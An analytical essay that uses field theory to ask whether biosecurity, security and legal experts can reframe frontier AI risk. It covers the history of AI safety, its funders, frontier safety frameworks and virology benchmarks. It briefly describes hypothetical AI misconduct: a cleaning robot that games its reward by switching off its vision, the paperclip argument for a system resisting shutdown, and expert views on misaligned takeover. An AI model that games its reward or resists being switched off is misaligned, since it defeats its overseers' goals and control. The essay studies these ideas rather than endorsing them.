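# Outside experts in AI safety: whether security, biosecurity and legal scholars can change how frontier AI risk is framed

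## How field theory explains change brought by outsiders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and AI safety is the study and practice of keeping them from causing serious harm. A small community concerned with existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival, first defined the subject. People from biosecurity, computer security, national security, law, safety engineering and AI ethics have since entered the debate, many with different ideas of what the danger is and what would prove it. The question is whether these outsiders can change how people frame frontier AI risk or whether they end up supplying expertise for a problem others have defined.

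A framing is an account of what the problem is, what causes it, what counts as evidence and what people should do about it. In the dominant framing of AI safety, the gravest risks are catastrophes that happen because someone misuses a highly capable model or humans lose control of one. The proposed remedy is to test models for dangerous abilities and to align them, which means making their aims and behavior match what their developers or users intend.

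Sociologists have used field theory to study similar contests in other settings, from civil rights to the mortgage market. The version in Neil Fligstein and Doug McAdam's 2011 article, *Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields*, is the most useful for understanding outsiders. Fligstein had studied the rise of the large corporation, and McAdam the civil rights movement. In their 2012 book, *A Theory of Fields*, they recall that as colleagues in Arizona in the late 1980s they came to think they were both working on the same problem, which was how groups build a stable order in some area of social life and how that order changes.

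### Fields and their members

A field is a social arena whose members take account of one another and share an idea of what is at stake, who has power and which moves are legitimate. Fields can nest. An office is a field inside a division, the division competes for money inside a firm, and the firm competes with other firms.

Membership in a field depends more on standing with the other members than on any objective criterion. The roughly 2,500 four-year colleges in the United States do not ordinarily form a single field, because each compares itself with a much smaller set of rivals. Fligstein and McAdam suggest that if Congress threatened the tax status of them all, they would become one field for as long as the fight lasted. The boundaries of AI safety can shift in the same way. A bill on who pays for damage caused by an AI model would bring in insurers and trial lawyers who had no place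 in an argument about alignment.

Members of a settled field agree on what is at stake in it without necessarily agreeing that it is fair, and they interpret one another's actions according to their own positions. In *The Gist of It*, the opening chapter of their book, Fligstein and McAdam expect powerful members to hold a self-serving view of the field and weaker members to hold an oppositional one. The powerful members, called incumbents, are those whose interests and views shape the field's purposes, rules and rewards. In AI safety, the incumbents are the community that first defined frontier risk. Challengers have little influence but can state an alternative. Most of the time they conform grudgingly and wait. Outside entrants come from another field and, unlike challengers, were not previously active in this one.

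Many fields also contain governance units, which oversee the rules from inside the field and are separate from the state. Examples include trade associations, university accreditors and bond rating agencies. Fligstein and McAdam doubt that these units are neutral. By informal custom, an American heads the World Bank and a European heads the International Monetary Fund, though both institutions ostensibly serve every country. Even without such a custom, a governance unit helps incumbents by taking over the daily work of running the field, making the rules look natural, and maintaining contacts with officials who can help in a crisis.

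### Why settled fields stay settled

Left alone, a field tends to reproduce itself. Incumbents built the prevailing worldview and depend on it, so they find it hard to imagine another, particularly when the current one has served them well. They also have more money and better contacts than challengers. Fligstein and McAdam compare the challengers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party's safest choice leaves all of them worse off. Together the challengers might overturn the order, but any one of them that tries and fails can expect the incumbents to retaliate, so each waits until the incumbents look weak. Government licences and regulatory ties add to the stability by certifying the dominant view and giving incumbents allies among officials who are likely to defend the status quo.

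American savings and loan banks had an especially easy time from 1945 until the mid-1970s. A federal rule, Regulation Q, capped the interest they could pay on deposits, and they lent the money to home buyers at a higher fixed rate. Fligstein and McAdam observe that the incumbents had to do very little to stay dominant as long as the gap between the two rates held.

In most fields, incumbents constantly watch each other and the challengers, and they have several ways to deal with a threat. They can imitate a rival, merge with it, or co-opt it, which means bringing it in on terms that leave their own control intact. In a crisis, they can win over some challengers with concessions, even a place in the ruling coalition, to try to head off a general revolt. If that is not enough, they can appeal to the state to restore order. All of these moves change the field somewhat, and a co-opted group may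 well believe that it has won.

### How outsiders upset a field

Fligstein and McAdam name four sources of serious trouble for a field: invasion by outside groups, shocks from other fields, actions of the state, and large crises such as wars or depressions. They consider shocks from nearby fields the most common, because fields depend on one another for money, customers or permission. When the Cold War ended and American defence spending fell, the Pentagon pushed its largest suppliers to merge. They could hardly refuse their biggest customer, and the industry shrank to three large aerospace contractors. The state is special because it alone has formal authority to set rules for most other fields. Wars and depressions are rare, but they can shake the state itself and the fields that depend on it.

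A shock starts a contest only if somebody sees it as a threat or an opportunity, secures an organisation through which to act, and then breaks the accepted rules about how to press a claim. Fligstein and McAdam illustrate this sequence with the arrest of Rosa Parks in December 1955 for refusing to give up her seat to a white man on a bus in Montgomery, Alabama. Police had arrested many black people for similar offences before, but this time civil rights leaders saw an opportunity. They persuaded most of the city's black ministers to urge their congregations to protest, and launched a one-day boycott of the buses. Fligstein and McAdam think there would have been no crisis if the leaders had complained through the usual channels. By the same reasoning, an alarming laboratory result about an AI model would change little until an organised group used it to justify a new demand.

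Invasion is the source of change that bears most directly on outside experts. Fligstein and McAdam argue that it is powerful because the field's conventions do not bind outsiders, who can therefore bring "new definitions of the situation" and new ways of acting. A law professor with a permanent post elsewhere can say that a field measures the wrong thing without the career risk that a researcher inside the field would take.

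Fligstein and McAdam's examples are mostly economic and rather combative. They include the hostile takeover, the foreign investor who enters a national industry, and the Teamsters union, whose drive to organise Californian farm workers in the 1970s upset the relative stability that Cesar Chavez had achieved there. None of these involves experts arriving with an argument, so it is unclear how well the theory fits such a case. Fligstein and McAdam also narrow the claim in their book. They write that most newcomers have few resources and want only a place in the field, which they hope to improve with time, and that powerful outsiders who mean to change the field's terms are far rarer.

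Whether outsiders succeed in invading a field depends on the strength of the incumbents, on whether challengers already in the field join them, and on the attitude of the state. Fligstein and McAdam consider major change likely when the state declines to protect the existing order and several challengers defect to the outsiders.

They set a demanding standard for what they call genuine transformation. Power within the field has to shift fundamentally, and an oppositional view has to become the dominant one. This is probably the least common end to a crisis, Fligstein and McAdam think, and it becomes more likely under some combination of three conditions:

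- an outside shock of unusual intensity
- the defection of some incumbents, or of their allies outside the field
- united opposition from virtually all the challengers

Challengers struggle to unite because each group must dilute the identity that has sustained it in favour of a broader one. The new view must also offer every group in the coalition something of value, build on what already exists and lift burdens that the old order imposed. A critic who wants AI companies to pay for present harms and one who wants secrecy around dangerous models may both reject the dominant framing but have no shared proposal.

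Fligstein and McAdam list four possible outcomes of a crisis. The old order may return with some adjustments, usually at the challengers' expense and most often because the state enforces a settlement. The field may break down into unorganised space, where nobody can impose an order and the groups move elsewhere or disappear. It may split into several fields whose members no longer compete with one another. Or the challengers may build a coalition and produce a new field.

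Three terms cover most of the possible outcomes when outside experts enter a field. Displacement means a new framing takes over and power in the field changes hands. Partition means the field splits into separate fields, each with its own framing. Absorption means incumbents take in the entrants, or their words and methods, and keep the final say. Absorption is one way an old order can return with adjustments, and it can look much like displacement unless examined closely.

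### Bourdieu's narrower door

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave outside forces a smaller role than Fligstein and McAdam did, though they drew much of their idea of a field from him. For Bourdieu, a field is a relatively closed world in which people hold higher or lower positions and compete for scarce rewards that the field provides. They compete using capital, the resources that count in that field, and habitus, the dispositions through which they understand and play the game. Bourdieu argued in *The Rules of Art* that economic crises, technical changes and political revolutions affect a field only through its own structure. He also explained the ideas people defend by their position in that structure.

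On Bourdieu's account, a general's rank or a virologist's publications carry weight in AI safety only as far as people in the field already value them. The effect of a government decree would likewise depend on how much the field respects officials. Fligstein and McAdam leave more room for newcomers with enough backing to bring their own rules without first earning standing under the old ones. Bourdieu's account would therefore lead us to expect biologists and lawyers to succeed by learning to argue as the incumbents do, while Fligstein and McAdam's would lead us to look for those who succeed because they refuse to argue that way.

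Fligstein and McAdam object that Bourdieu wrote mostly about individuals pursuing position. They say he wrote little about how groups hold together or how one field disturbs another, though they allow for exceptions such as *The State Nobility*. Their emphasis on groups is useful here because experts who enter AI safety usually do so through an institute, an agency or a company.

### Whether the theory can fail

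A year after the article appeared, Goldstone and Useem (2012) criticized it at length in *Putting Values and Institutions Back into the Theory of Strategic Action Fields*. They accepted that people compete in fields but disputed where change comes from. Fligstein and McAdam had written that skilled incumbents defend the status quo, which implies that a new frame will come from invaders or challengers. Goldstone and Useem call this "plainly false". Gorbachev launched perestroika in the Soviet Union well before any challenger had made an impact, and Toyota's own leaders remade its labour rules and factories to compete with General Motors. Goldstone and Useem add that in their research on revolutions and prisons, change usually began with reforms from above.

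This is the strongest of their objections when applied to AI safety, because the people who lead the field may revise their own framing. Suppose a developer widens its safety tests in the year that a group of biologists joins the debate. The biologists may have caused the change, or the developer may already have been open to it.

Goldstone and Useem also object that the theory leaves out values and treats institutions as tools of the powerful. A state must raise revenue and meet its own responsibilities, which often brings it into conflict with elites. In a democratic body, a governance unit exists to protect weaker members from stronger ones, even if the strong keep trying to capture it.

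Goldstone and Useem also object to Fligstein and McAdam's list of shocks, which includes invasions, wars and state actions. They argue that if the list means such events tend to upset fields, it is wrong, because the great majority of fields come through them intact. If it means that one of these causes lies behind every upset, it is too vague, because it does not specify which state actions are destabilising. Fligstein and McAdam had given the example of a new university cancer centre that leads, through a chain of events, to budget cuts averaging 3 per cent at other campuses. Goldstone and Useem consider this routine reallocation, which happens every day in almost any organisation. In their view, the theory fails to distinguish such routine changes from crises, which is the distinction it most needs to make.

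Rojas (2012) discusses Fligstein and McAdam's rejoinder in *fligstein/mcadam vs. goldstone/useem*, a post on a sociology blog. According to Rojas, they simply disagreed that the theory was untestable, and they answered the point about values by referring to their forthcoming book. Rojas found some of their replies plausible but thought they had not grasped the importance of the state's autonomy or of collapses that elites bring about themselves.

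In the book, Fligstein and McAdam soften one of the disputed claims, writing that new frames will "generally" originate with invaders or challengers, where the article made no exceptions. They keep the list of shocks and add a sentence that makes it longer but no more precise. They also say that historically minded scholars can use the theory as a set of "orienting concepts" for making sense of a single case, while those looking for general laws can test the book's eight propositions across many cases. In *The Field of Theory*, a reply to another hostile reviewer, Stephan Fuchs, they defend an "empirically driven" idea of theory.

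A drawback of that choice is that orienting concepts can be more or less useful, but they cannot be wrong. Propositions cannot be disproved either if the analyst defines their terms only after the outcome is known, and the theory then only redescribes what happened. The analyst can always conclude that the incumbents were weak when outsiders win and strong when they lose. The state can also explain either outcome, as a source of shocks or as a protector of the existing order. So can ties to other fields, which Fligstein and McAdam describe as a source of both strength and weakness.

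Field theory can be proved wrong if the terms of the test are set in advance. Goldstone and Useem ask for specific events and relationships among specific actors, followed by a search of the record for their presence or absence. For an invasion by outside experts, that would mean measuring the incumbents' hold on money, posts and access to officials before the newcomers arrive, naming the insiders who changed sides, and dating the state's decisions. Repeated cases of outsiders who transformed a field despite strong incumbents, no defectors and a hostile state would then count against Fligstein and McAdam. So would cases of outsiders who had every advantage and changed nothing. The strongest evidence against their claim about new frames would be a run of cases in which incumbents reframed the problem before anyone pressed them to. Because the theory's propositions concern what is likely, a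 few episodes from one young field cannot settle whether they are true, but they can show whether the theory identifies the right factors to examine.

### Four tests for the AI cases

A field can adopt an outsider's vocabulary without adopting anything else, so "influence" is too vague a term for comparing groups of entrants. This section compares them using four working tests, listed below, which do not come from Fligstein and McAdam or their critics.

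1. Did the entrants change the definition of the harm? The field would have to treat as central some injury, or some cause of injury, that it had previously ignored or thought minor.
2. Did they change the evidence that counts? An example would be a field that used to accept a model's score on a written exam and now wants a trial with human participants.
3. Did they change the remedies that the field requires? Advice that developers may ignore does not meet this test, whereas a duty with a penalty attached does.
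4. Did they change who holds the posts, the money and the final say? Appointments and grants are fairly easy to trace. The final say is harder to see, and the best sign of it is a disagreement: whose objection can stop the release of a model?

Dates matter for all four, given Goldstone and Useem's point about reform from above, because a change that incumbents began before the entrants arrived is not evidence of the entrants' power.

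Displacement requires a change on every test. In a partition, the entrants gain posts, money and the final say, but only in a separate field of their own, while the incumbents keep the old framing in theirs. Absorption occurs when the accepted harm, evidence and remedies change but the incumbents keep control. For example, a company might hire virologists, adopt their account of the danger, rewrite its model tests on their advice and make the safeguards they ask for compulsory. If its executives can still release a model over the virologists' objection, the company has absorbed them, even if its model tests are much better than before.

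## Who first defined frontier risk, and how they entered machine learning

The established figures in AI safety were once outsiders to machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Many came from philosophy, or from internet forums where people argued about the far future. They wanted academics in the field to consider their arguments, but most ignored them for years. Even so, people who shared their fears went on to found several of the companies that build frontier AI.

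### From a thought experiment to a research agenda

*Contesting AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, traces the idea that AI threatens human existence to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He warned that machines able to "transcend some of the limitations of their designers" might come to dominate people.

The fear gained an institution in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer with no academic post, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, developed an argument for it. In a 2003 paper, he described a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which, without malice, destroys humanity by using every resource it can reach. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* developed the two claims behind this example: a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, and nearly every goal is easier to reach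 with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. If both are true, a small mistake in the goal of a powerful enough system could be fatal.

David Krueger, a professor of AI in Montreal, says in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, that until quite recently most academics wrote off the whole AI safety community as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

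Bostrom's argument also gave a machine-learning researcher very little to do. That changed in 2016 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and five colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits the paper with turning the philosophers' concern into a technical agenda of five problems. Amodei and colleagues illustrated them with a cleaning robot:

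- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: a robot that earns its reward for seeing no mess turns off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot has to learn what its owner wants thrown away without asking about every object.
- Safe exploration: it may try out new ways of mopping, but it must never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
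- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office become dangerous on a factory floor.

Amodei and colleagues wrote that researchers could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios, which tended to make the discussion speculative. A researcher could therefore publish on reward hacking without holding any view on human extinction. The newcomers got a hearing once they argued in terms that machine learning researchers already respected, as Bourdieu would have expected.

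In the same year Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Researchers there and elsewhere treated alignment largely as a mathematical problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a system watches what a person does and infers the goal that best explains it. The alignment community was still small when *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) surveyed it. It met in workshops at the big AI conferences and had no conference of its own, whereas researchers on fairness in machine learning had had one since 2017. Extinction remained its defining risk, and Andrus and colleagues thought concern on that scale was unusual in engineering.

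### Money, jobs and a one-sentence statement

The entrants began work without waiting for university jobs. Much of their money came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and came to rank AI among the gravest threats to humanity. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a funder with close ties to the movement, gave more than $205 million to work on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025. Transformer, which reported the figure, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

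Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, launched the FTX Future Fund in 2022, and it closed the same year when his company went bankrupt. Some of its grants paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching. Shazeda Ahmed, a social scientist who studied the fund, told Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that recipients saw the money as an ordinary grant and did not ask about the ideological project behind it.

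Jobs inside companies probably mattered more than grants. Concern about safety was at least part of why DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement and now criticises it, argues in the same discussion that the profit motive explains at most half of these companies' conduct. Motives are hard to check, but the entrants clearly never had to persuade the leaders of an established frontier AI industry, because they and their sympathisers founded much of it.

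People also moved between the new organisations. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, worked at OpenAI, and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The movement then turned to the public and to governments. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, held an invitation-only conference at Asilomar in California in 2017, issued principles for AI, and in 2023 called for a pause in AI development. Blue and Hogan (2024) compare this with the earlier Asilomar conferences on recombinant DNA and argue that the institute adopted problematic parts of that model of expert-led regulation.

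In May 2023 another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leading machine-learning scientists. That autumn the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning in a speech to the European Parliament. A year later the Commission made Bengio chair of a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026, *AI going rogue?*).

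A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on an effective altruism forum, doubts that the community deserves credit for making ideas about the danger of AI mainstream, because *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had spread them long before. The films may well explain why politicians found the danger easy to grasp, but not why these ideas reached politicians together with a research agenda.

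### How a frontier safety framework works

The newcomers' main practical achievement is the frontier safety framework, a published policy in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic released the first in September 2023 under the name Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year.

A framework is a set of conditional promises. The developer names routes to catastrophe, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or taking over AI research. For each route, it sets a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. The threshold for AI research might be the ability to do a junior researcher's whole job.

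The developer then tests its models, ideally both during training and before release. A prudent developer sets a warning level somewhat below the threshold, because testers can miss an ability and the model may improve before the next tests. The safeguards have to be in place once a model reaches the threshold. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, from theft, while others restrict what users can get the model to do. A developer without these safeguards is supposed to withhold the model or stop training it.

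Ajeya Cotra, one of 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, described the hope behind such policies. Tests would show that the trend from GPT-4 was heading for danger at GPT-7 before anyone had built it, and the developer would already have written down how it would tighten security and which officials it would inform.

The developer chooses the thresholds, interprets the results and can rewrite the policy. *Whose Safety?* (2026) objects that companies design these frameworks internally instead of through democratic deliberation, and that the frameworks' conditional logic leaves no place for harms to Black people. Thresholds require a company to act when a model gains a capability, but a hiring tool that turns away qualified Black applicants needs no new capability to do so, and the harm therefore triggers no duty to act. The company may have other policies against discrimination,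 but its framework does not require it to apply them.

### What Ahmed and colleagues found

In 2022, while the Future Fund was still making grants, Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began to study how the AI safety community sustained itself. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) classes their paper, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), as an ethnography based on observing forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. In the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says the team began with the Future Fund to see who worked on AI safety, and also looked early on at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation for effective altruists.

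The team examined four sites, according to a talk summary from their research centre, Princeton CITP. The first was community-building through career advice and web forums. 80,000 Hours rated causes by importance, tractability and neglect, judged that AI risk did well on all three, and directed people to jobs at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On the forums, newcomers could discuss the subject without embarrassment. But full membership of the Alignment Forum, where many researchers publish, requires "significant trust" from existing members, and a professional job in alignment is not enough.

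The second site was forecasting, including predictions of when AI will match human abilities. The third was research papers, many of which appeared on forums without peer review, so others could build on them quickly. The fourth was prize competitions, which reward work on questions the community has chosen.

Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Its recruitment and its research support each other. For instance, a forecast that human-level AI is near makes a career in safety look urgent, and some of the people who join because of it will write later forecasts. Members also hold posts across industry, universities and policy organisations, which in the team's view secures the community a lasting voice in debates about AI.

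This account of how the framing spread is convincing, but it cannot show that the framing is wrong, because a close-knit group may still be right about a danger. The team was not neutral either. The paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power, and Jenna Burrell, one of the issue's editors, told Hendrix that contributors helped review one another's work. Ahmed's complaint that safety researchers skip peer review would be stronger if her own paper had had more independent reviewers.

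Reactions inside the community ranged from indifference to agreement. Someone posted a link to the paper on a forum popular with alignment researchers and got two responses, both about how hard the text was to read. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* accepts the criticism that the community leans heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes requiring researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders can check them. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the non-profit Apollo Research, defended the community's informal habits to Transformer, saying that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish, which is a very long time at the frontier. A commenter at Transformer agreed that the field was insular and thought this had also left it unable to explain itself to the public.

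### A narrower concept than preventing harm

Many researchers would say that AI safety means preventing harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, call this the Safety Conception and argue that the field often fails to act on it. They distinguish the manifest concept, which people believe they are using, from the operative concept, which determines how they classify actual cases. They argue that although the manifest concept of AI safety covers any harm from an AI system, the operative concept tends to cover catastrophes from future systems.

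Their evidence is how researchers and organisations describe their own work. The Alignment Forum's founders said their main reason for creating it was that misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. In a 2021 paper, researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined safety research as making machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme ones. Research on bias, privacy or misinformation also aims to prevent harm, but people in the field often treat it as marginal.

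Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering that should use its methods also restricts the field. Applied strictly, this view would exclude Bostrom's arguments, which helped to start the field.

They then argue that the best concept of AI safety would explain why typical projects in the field belong together and would help to reduce harm. They think the Safety Conception does both, because it lets people judge projects on their merits and gives researchers on social harms a voice when officials discuss AI safety. They also deny that it is too broad to mean anything, since it would still largely exclude questions about who may legitimately hold power over AI and about justice for people AI has already harmed.

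Harding and Kirk-Giannini rely on quotations from prominent documents, which show what leading figures emphasise but not how often the field turns other work away. A researcher could also accept the broad definition and still spend all their funding on preventing catastrophes, because they think catastrophes would do the most harm. The field has also broadened a little. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that it has taken in work on governance and system safety in response to its critics. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right that the label affects whom officials consult as experts.

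### Size and disagreements

About 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. That is still a small workforce for a field whose warnings have reached heads of government. About 600 did technical research, and 500 worked on governance, policy or advocacy. These are rough estimates of staff at 70 technical organisations and 45 others. They leave out many academics and Chinese institutes, and they probably overcount staff at some broad research centres that work only partly on AI safety. The total is likely to be higher now, since training fellowships were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, though not all of them will stay in the field.

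Its members disagree about many things. The 17 interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* took place between March 2023 and February 2024, so they are a historical record of expert opinion from the GPT-4 period. The numbers below are minimums, because not every topic came up in every interview.

| View | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI could take over and cause a catastrophe | 7 | 2 |
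| Regulation is an important way to prevent one | 7 | 2 |
| Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's inner workings, is among the most promising research | 6 | 2 |
| AI development should slow down | 3 | 1 |

Alex Turner, one of the two who rejected the usual takeover story, thought an AI would seize power only if a person asked it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1 per cent and of permanent extreme inequality at about 5 per cent. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, worried that AI systems unable to follow social rules would destroy trust in banks and courts. She also thought the field's computer scientists misunderstood norms because they did not consult social scientists.

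The experts criticized their own movement. Nine thought it had relied too much on abstract arguments such as Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's, though Evan Hubinger argued that theory had been the best work available before there were capable models to experiment on. Eight called the field too insular, and five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. Daniel Filan compared the situation to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies, which he said might suggest that something had gone wrong.

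Everyone in the sample accepted to some degree that AI could be an existential risk, and nobody from MIRI was available. The interviews therefore leave out outright sceptics and some of the most pessimistic insiders, so the real range of opinion was probably wider.

### One field or a coalition

AI safety fits Fligstein and McAdam's definition of a field, because even the dissenters among the 17 experts were arguing about how to avoid a catastrophe.

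However, laboratories, funders and researchers do not all want the same thing. Laboratories have products to sell. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through research papers for unflattering implications. Funders mainly want to reduce the risk, and the field is so small that a few grants can make a topic fashionable. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers for it. Many researchers want access to the best models, which companies control.

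Protest groups such as PauseAI have a fourth interest, which is to stop development. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that the experts issued warnings before they had built a broad coalition to turn public anger into political action.

Work on frontier risk is most accurately described as a single field run by a coalition. The coalition's members mostly agree on the problem but disagree about who should control the response.

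In a tightly united field, a biologist or lawyer new to it would have to meet one shared standard, and anyone the leaders rejected would have few other ways in. In a coalition, someone whom a laboratory turns away can try a funder or a government institute, and may find allies among researchers who want independent tests. Such allies are potential defectors, whose support would make a transformation of the field more likely. But winning over one partner does not bind the others, so a company can still release a model that fails a new safety test a funder has paid for.

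### Applying the four tests to the first entry

Newcomers to machine learning partly changed how the field defines harm from AI. *Big Picture AI Safety* cites a survey of 2,704 machine-learning researchers in which the median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The field is clearly considering this danger, but only the frontier developers have built formal policies around it.

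The newcomers conceded nearly as much as they gained on what counted as evidence. They had arrived with philosophical arguments, but they won respect by running experiments. They also introduced the measurement of dangerous capabilities to a field that had mostly tested whether models were good at useful tasks.

They changed the remedies less than the number of published frameworks suggests. A framework binds the company that wrote it, and that company can amend it. A framework does not meet the third test unless a law or other outside authority gives it force.

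The entrants did best at getting posts and money, largely by creating their own. It is harder to judge whether they gained the final say over decisions. Amodei, who led the work on *Concrete Problems*, is now chief executive of Anthropic, so in one sense an entrant decides whether its models go on sale. But he also has to consider investors and competitors, and the researchers whose papers went through OpenAI's review plainly did not have the final say over them.

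This was closer to partition. The entrants built a separate field with its own funders, forums and training programmes, and from there gained a strong position in the industry. It was not displacement, because they never took over machine learning as a whole. Insiders also helped them. Russell, Hinton and Bengio were established scientists when they took up the cause, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is on record as having been motivated largely by safety. Goldstone and Useem would call some of this reform from above.

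Later outsiders will find it much harder to start an AI laboratory and choose its priorities, as a few founders could in 2010. By 2025, the computing power to train a single frontier model cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

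## Biosecurity specialists and the risk of AI-assisted bioweapons

Biosecurity is the protection of people, animals and crops from dangerous pathogens, whether they spread naturally, escape from a laboratory or are released in a deliberate attack. Biological weapons were among the first frontier risks for which AI developers built specific tests and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), every safety framework that frontier developers had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk. Anthropic finds this striking because large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are general-purpose and few are designed for biology.

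Anthropic says it prioritizes this risk partly because a virus can spread far beyond the people an attacker first infects. Its other reason is that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory equipment have made materials easier to get, so a lack of know-how is now a larger part of what holds attackers back. Biosecurity specialists were arguing over similar claims about synthetic biology years before chatbots could answer questions about it.

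### How one funder changed biosecurity

In *Ignore Bill Gates* (2017), Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, linked earlier bursts of attention to bioterrorism to particular incidents, such as a white supremacist's purchase of plague bacteria in 1995 and the anthrax letters of 2001. Bill Gates had prompted a new one by raising the threat at a security conference in Munich. Lentzos thought terrorists had neither the ability nor the motive to use a powerful biological weapon, and that talk of them might draw attention away from governments. She had also disputed that synthetic biology was making such weapons easy to produce, since even experts struggle to make a pathogen more dangerous.

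Biosecurity covers risks ranging from natural disease through laboratory accidents and negligence to deliberate misuse. In 2019 Lentzos argued that Open Philanthropy, the AI safety funder now called Coefficient Giving, was putting large sums into one "extremely unlikely" part of that range, global catastrophes, and drawing many of the field's experienced researchers into it. She warned that this might permanently narrow what the field studied and which policies it considered. She also thought Open Philanthropy had become powerful in international biosecurity policy faster than academics could examine its influence.

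The grants were large for a small field. Good Ventures' *CHS — Biosecurity, Global Health Security, Global Catastrophic Risks* (2019) records a grant of $19.5 million over three years to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, while Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2019) lists the same grant as about $20.2 million. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, says it received biosecurity grants in October 2017 and July 2018, and later a third. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, puts the programme's total at more than 140 grants and $260 million, though much of that came after Lentzos wrote.

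The funder was also open about whom it wanted to support. In *Open Philanthropy Project biosecurity update*, a 2018 talk to effective altruists, programme officer Claire Zabel described paying for graduate study and internships to help people who were "relatively value aligned with our view on biosecurity" and particularly interested in global catastrophes.

Effective altruists who discussed Lentzos's article had several replies. One, a professional adviser to philanthropists, said she assumed the money had to come at the expense of other work, when the funder could support that work too. He also thought it inconsistent to mourn the loss of brilliant researchers while assuming that money, not argument, had changed their minds. He added that governments also steer research and seldom look beyond the next election. A later discussion, *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, drew attention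 to other donors in the field.

The most informative reply came from someone who had talked to biosecurity researchers and largely confirmed her account. The researchers were excited about a major new funder but wary of how suddenly it had changed which research could get funded, and some established researchers had moved to catastrophic risks as a result. Many thought those risks were a valid concern, but not important enough to overwhelm everything else.

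Lentzos was probably right that one foundation had changed the field's direction. It is harder to judge whether the new direction was wrong, because that depends on the probability of events that have never happened. A donor who cares about the worst outcomes can want to pay to prevent them even while accepting that they are very unlikely.

A leading funder of AI safety had been supporting and training the biosecurity specialists who worried most about extreme events since before language models were capable in biology. By the time the models improved, these specialists and the AI safety community already agreed on what sort of disaster mattered most, so the specialists did not simply bring the fear of catastrophic bioweapons into AI safety from outside.

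### From a virology test to the first safeguards

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. The test is a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models, and covers practical problems that come up in virology laboratories. The person or model taking it has to pick out every correct statement from a list. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety co-wrote it, so the test was partly the work of the AI safety community.

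SecureBio gave the same questions to virologists, who could look up anything but could not ask an AI model or a colleague. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the best model outperformed 94 per cent of the virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. Anthropic's Claude models went from below the expert score to well above it within a year.

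In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3, the first safeguards that a developer had switched on because of a biological threshold. Automated filters monitor the user's questions and the model's answers and block a narrow class of dangerous content.

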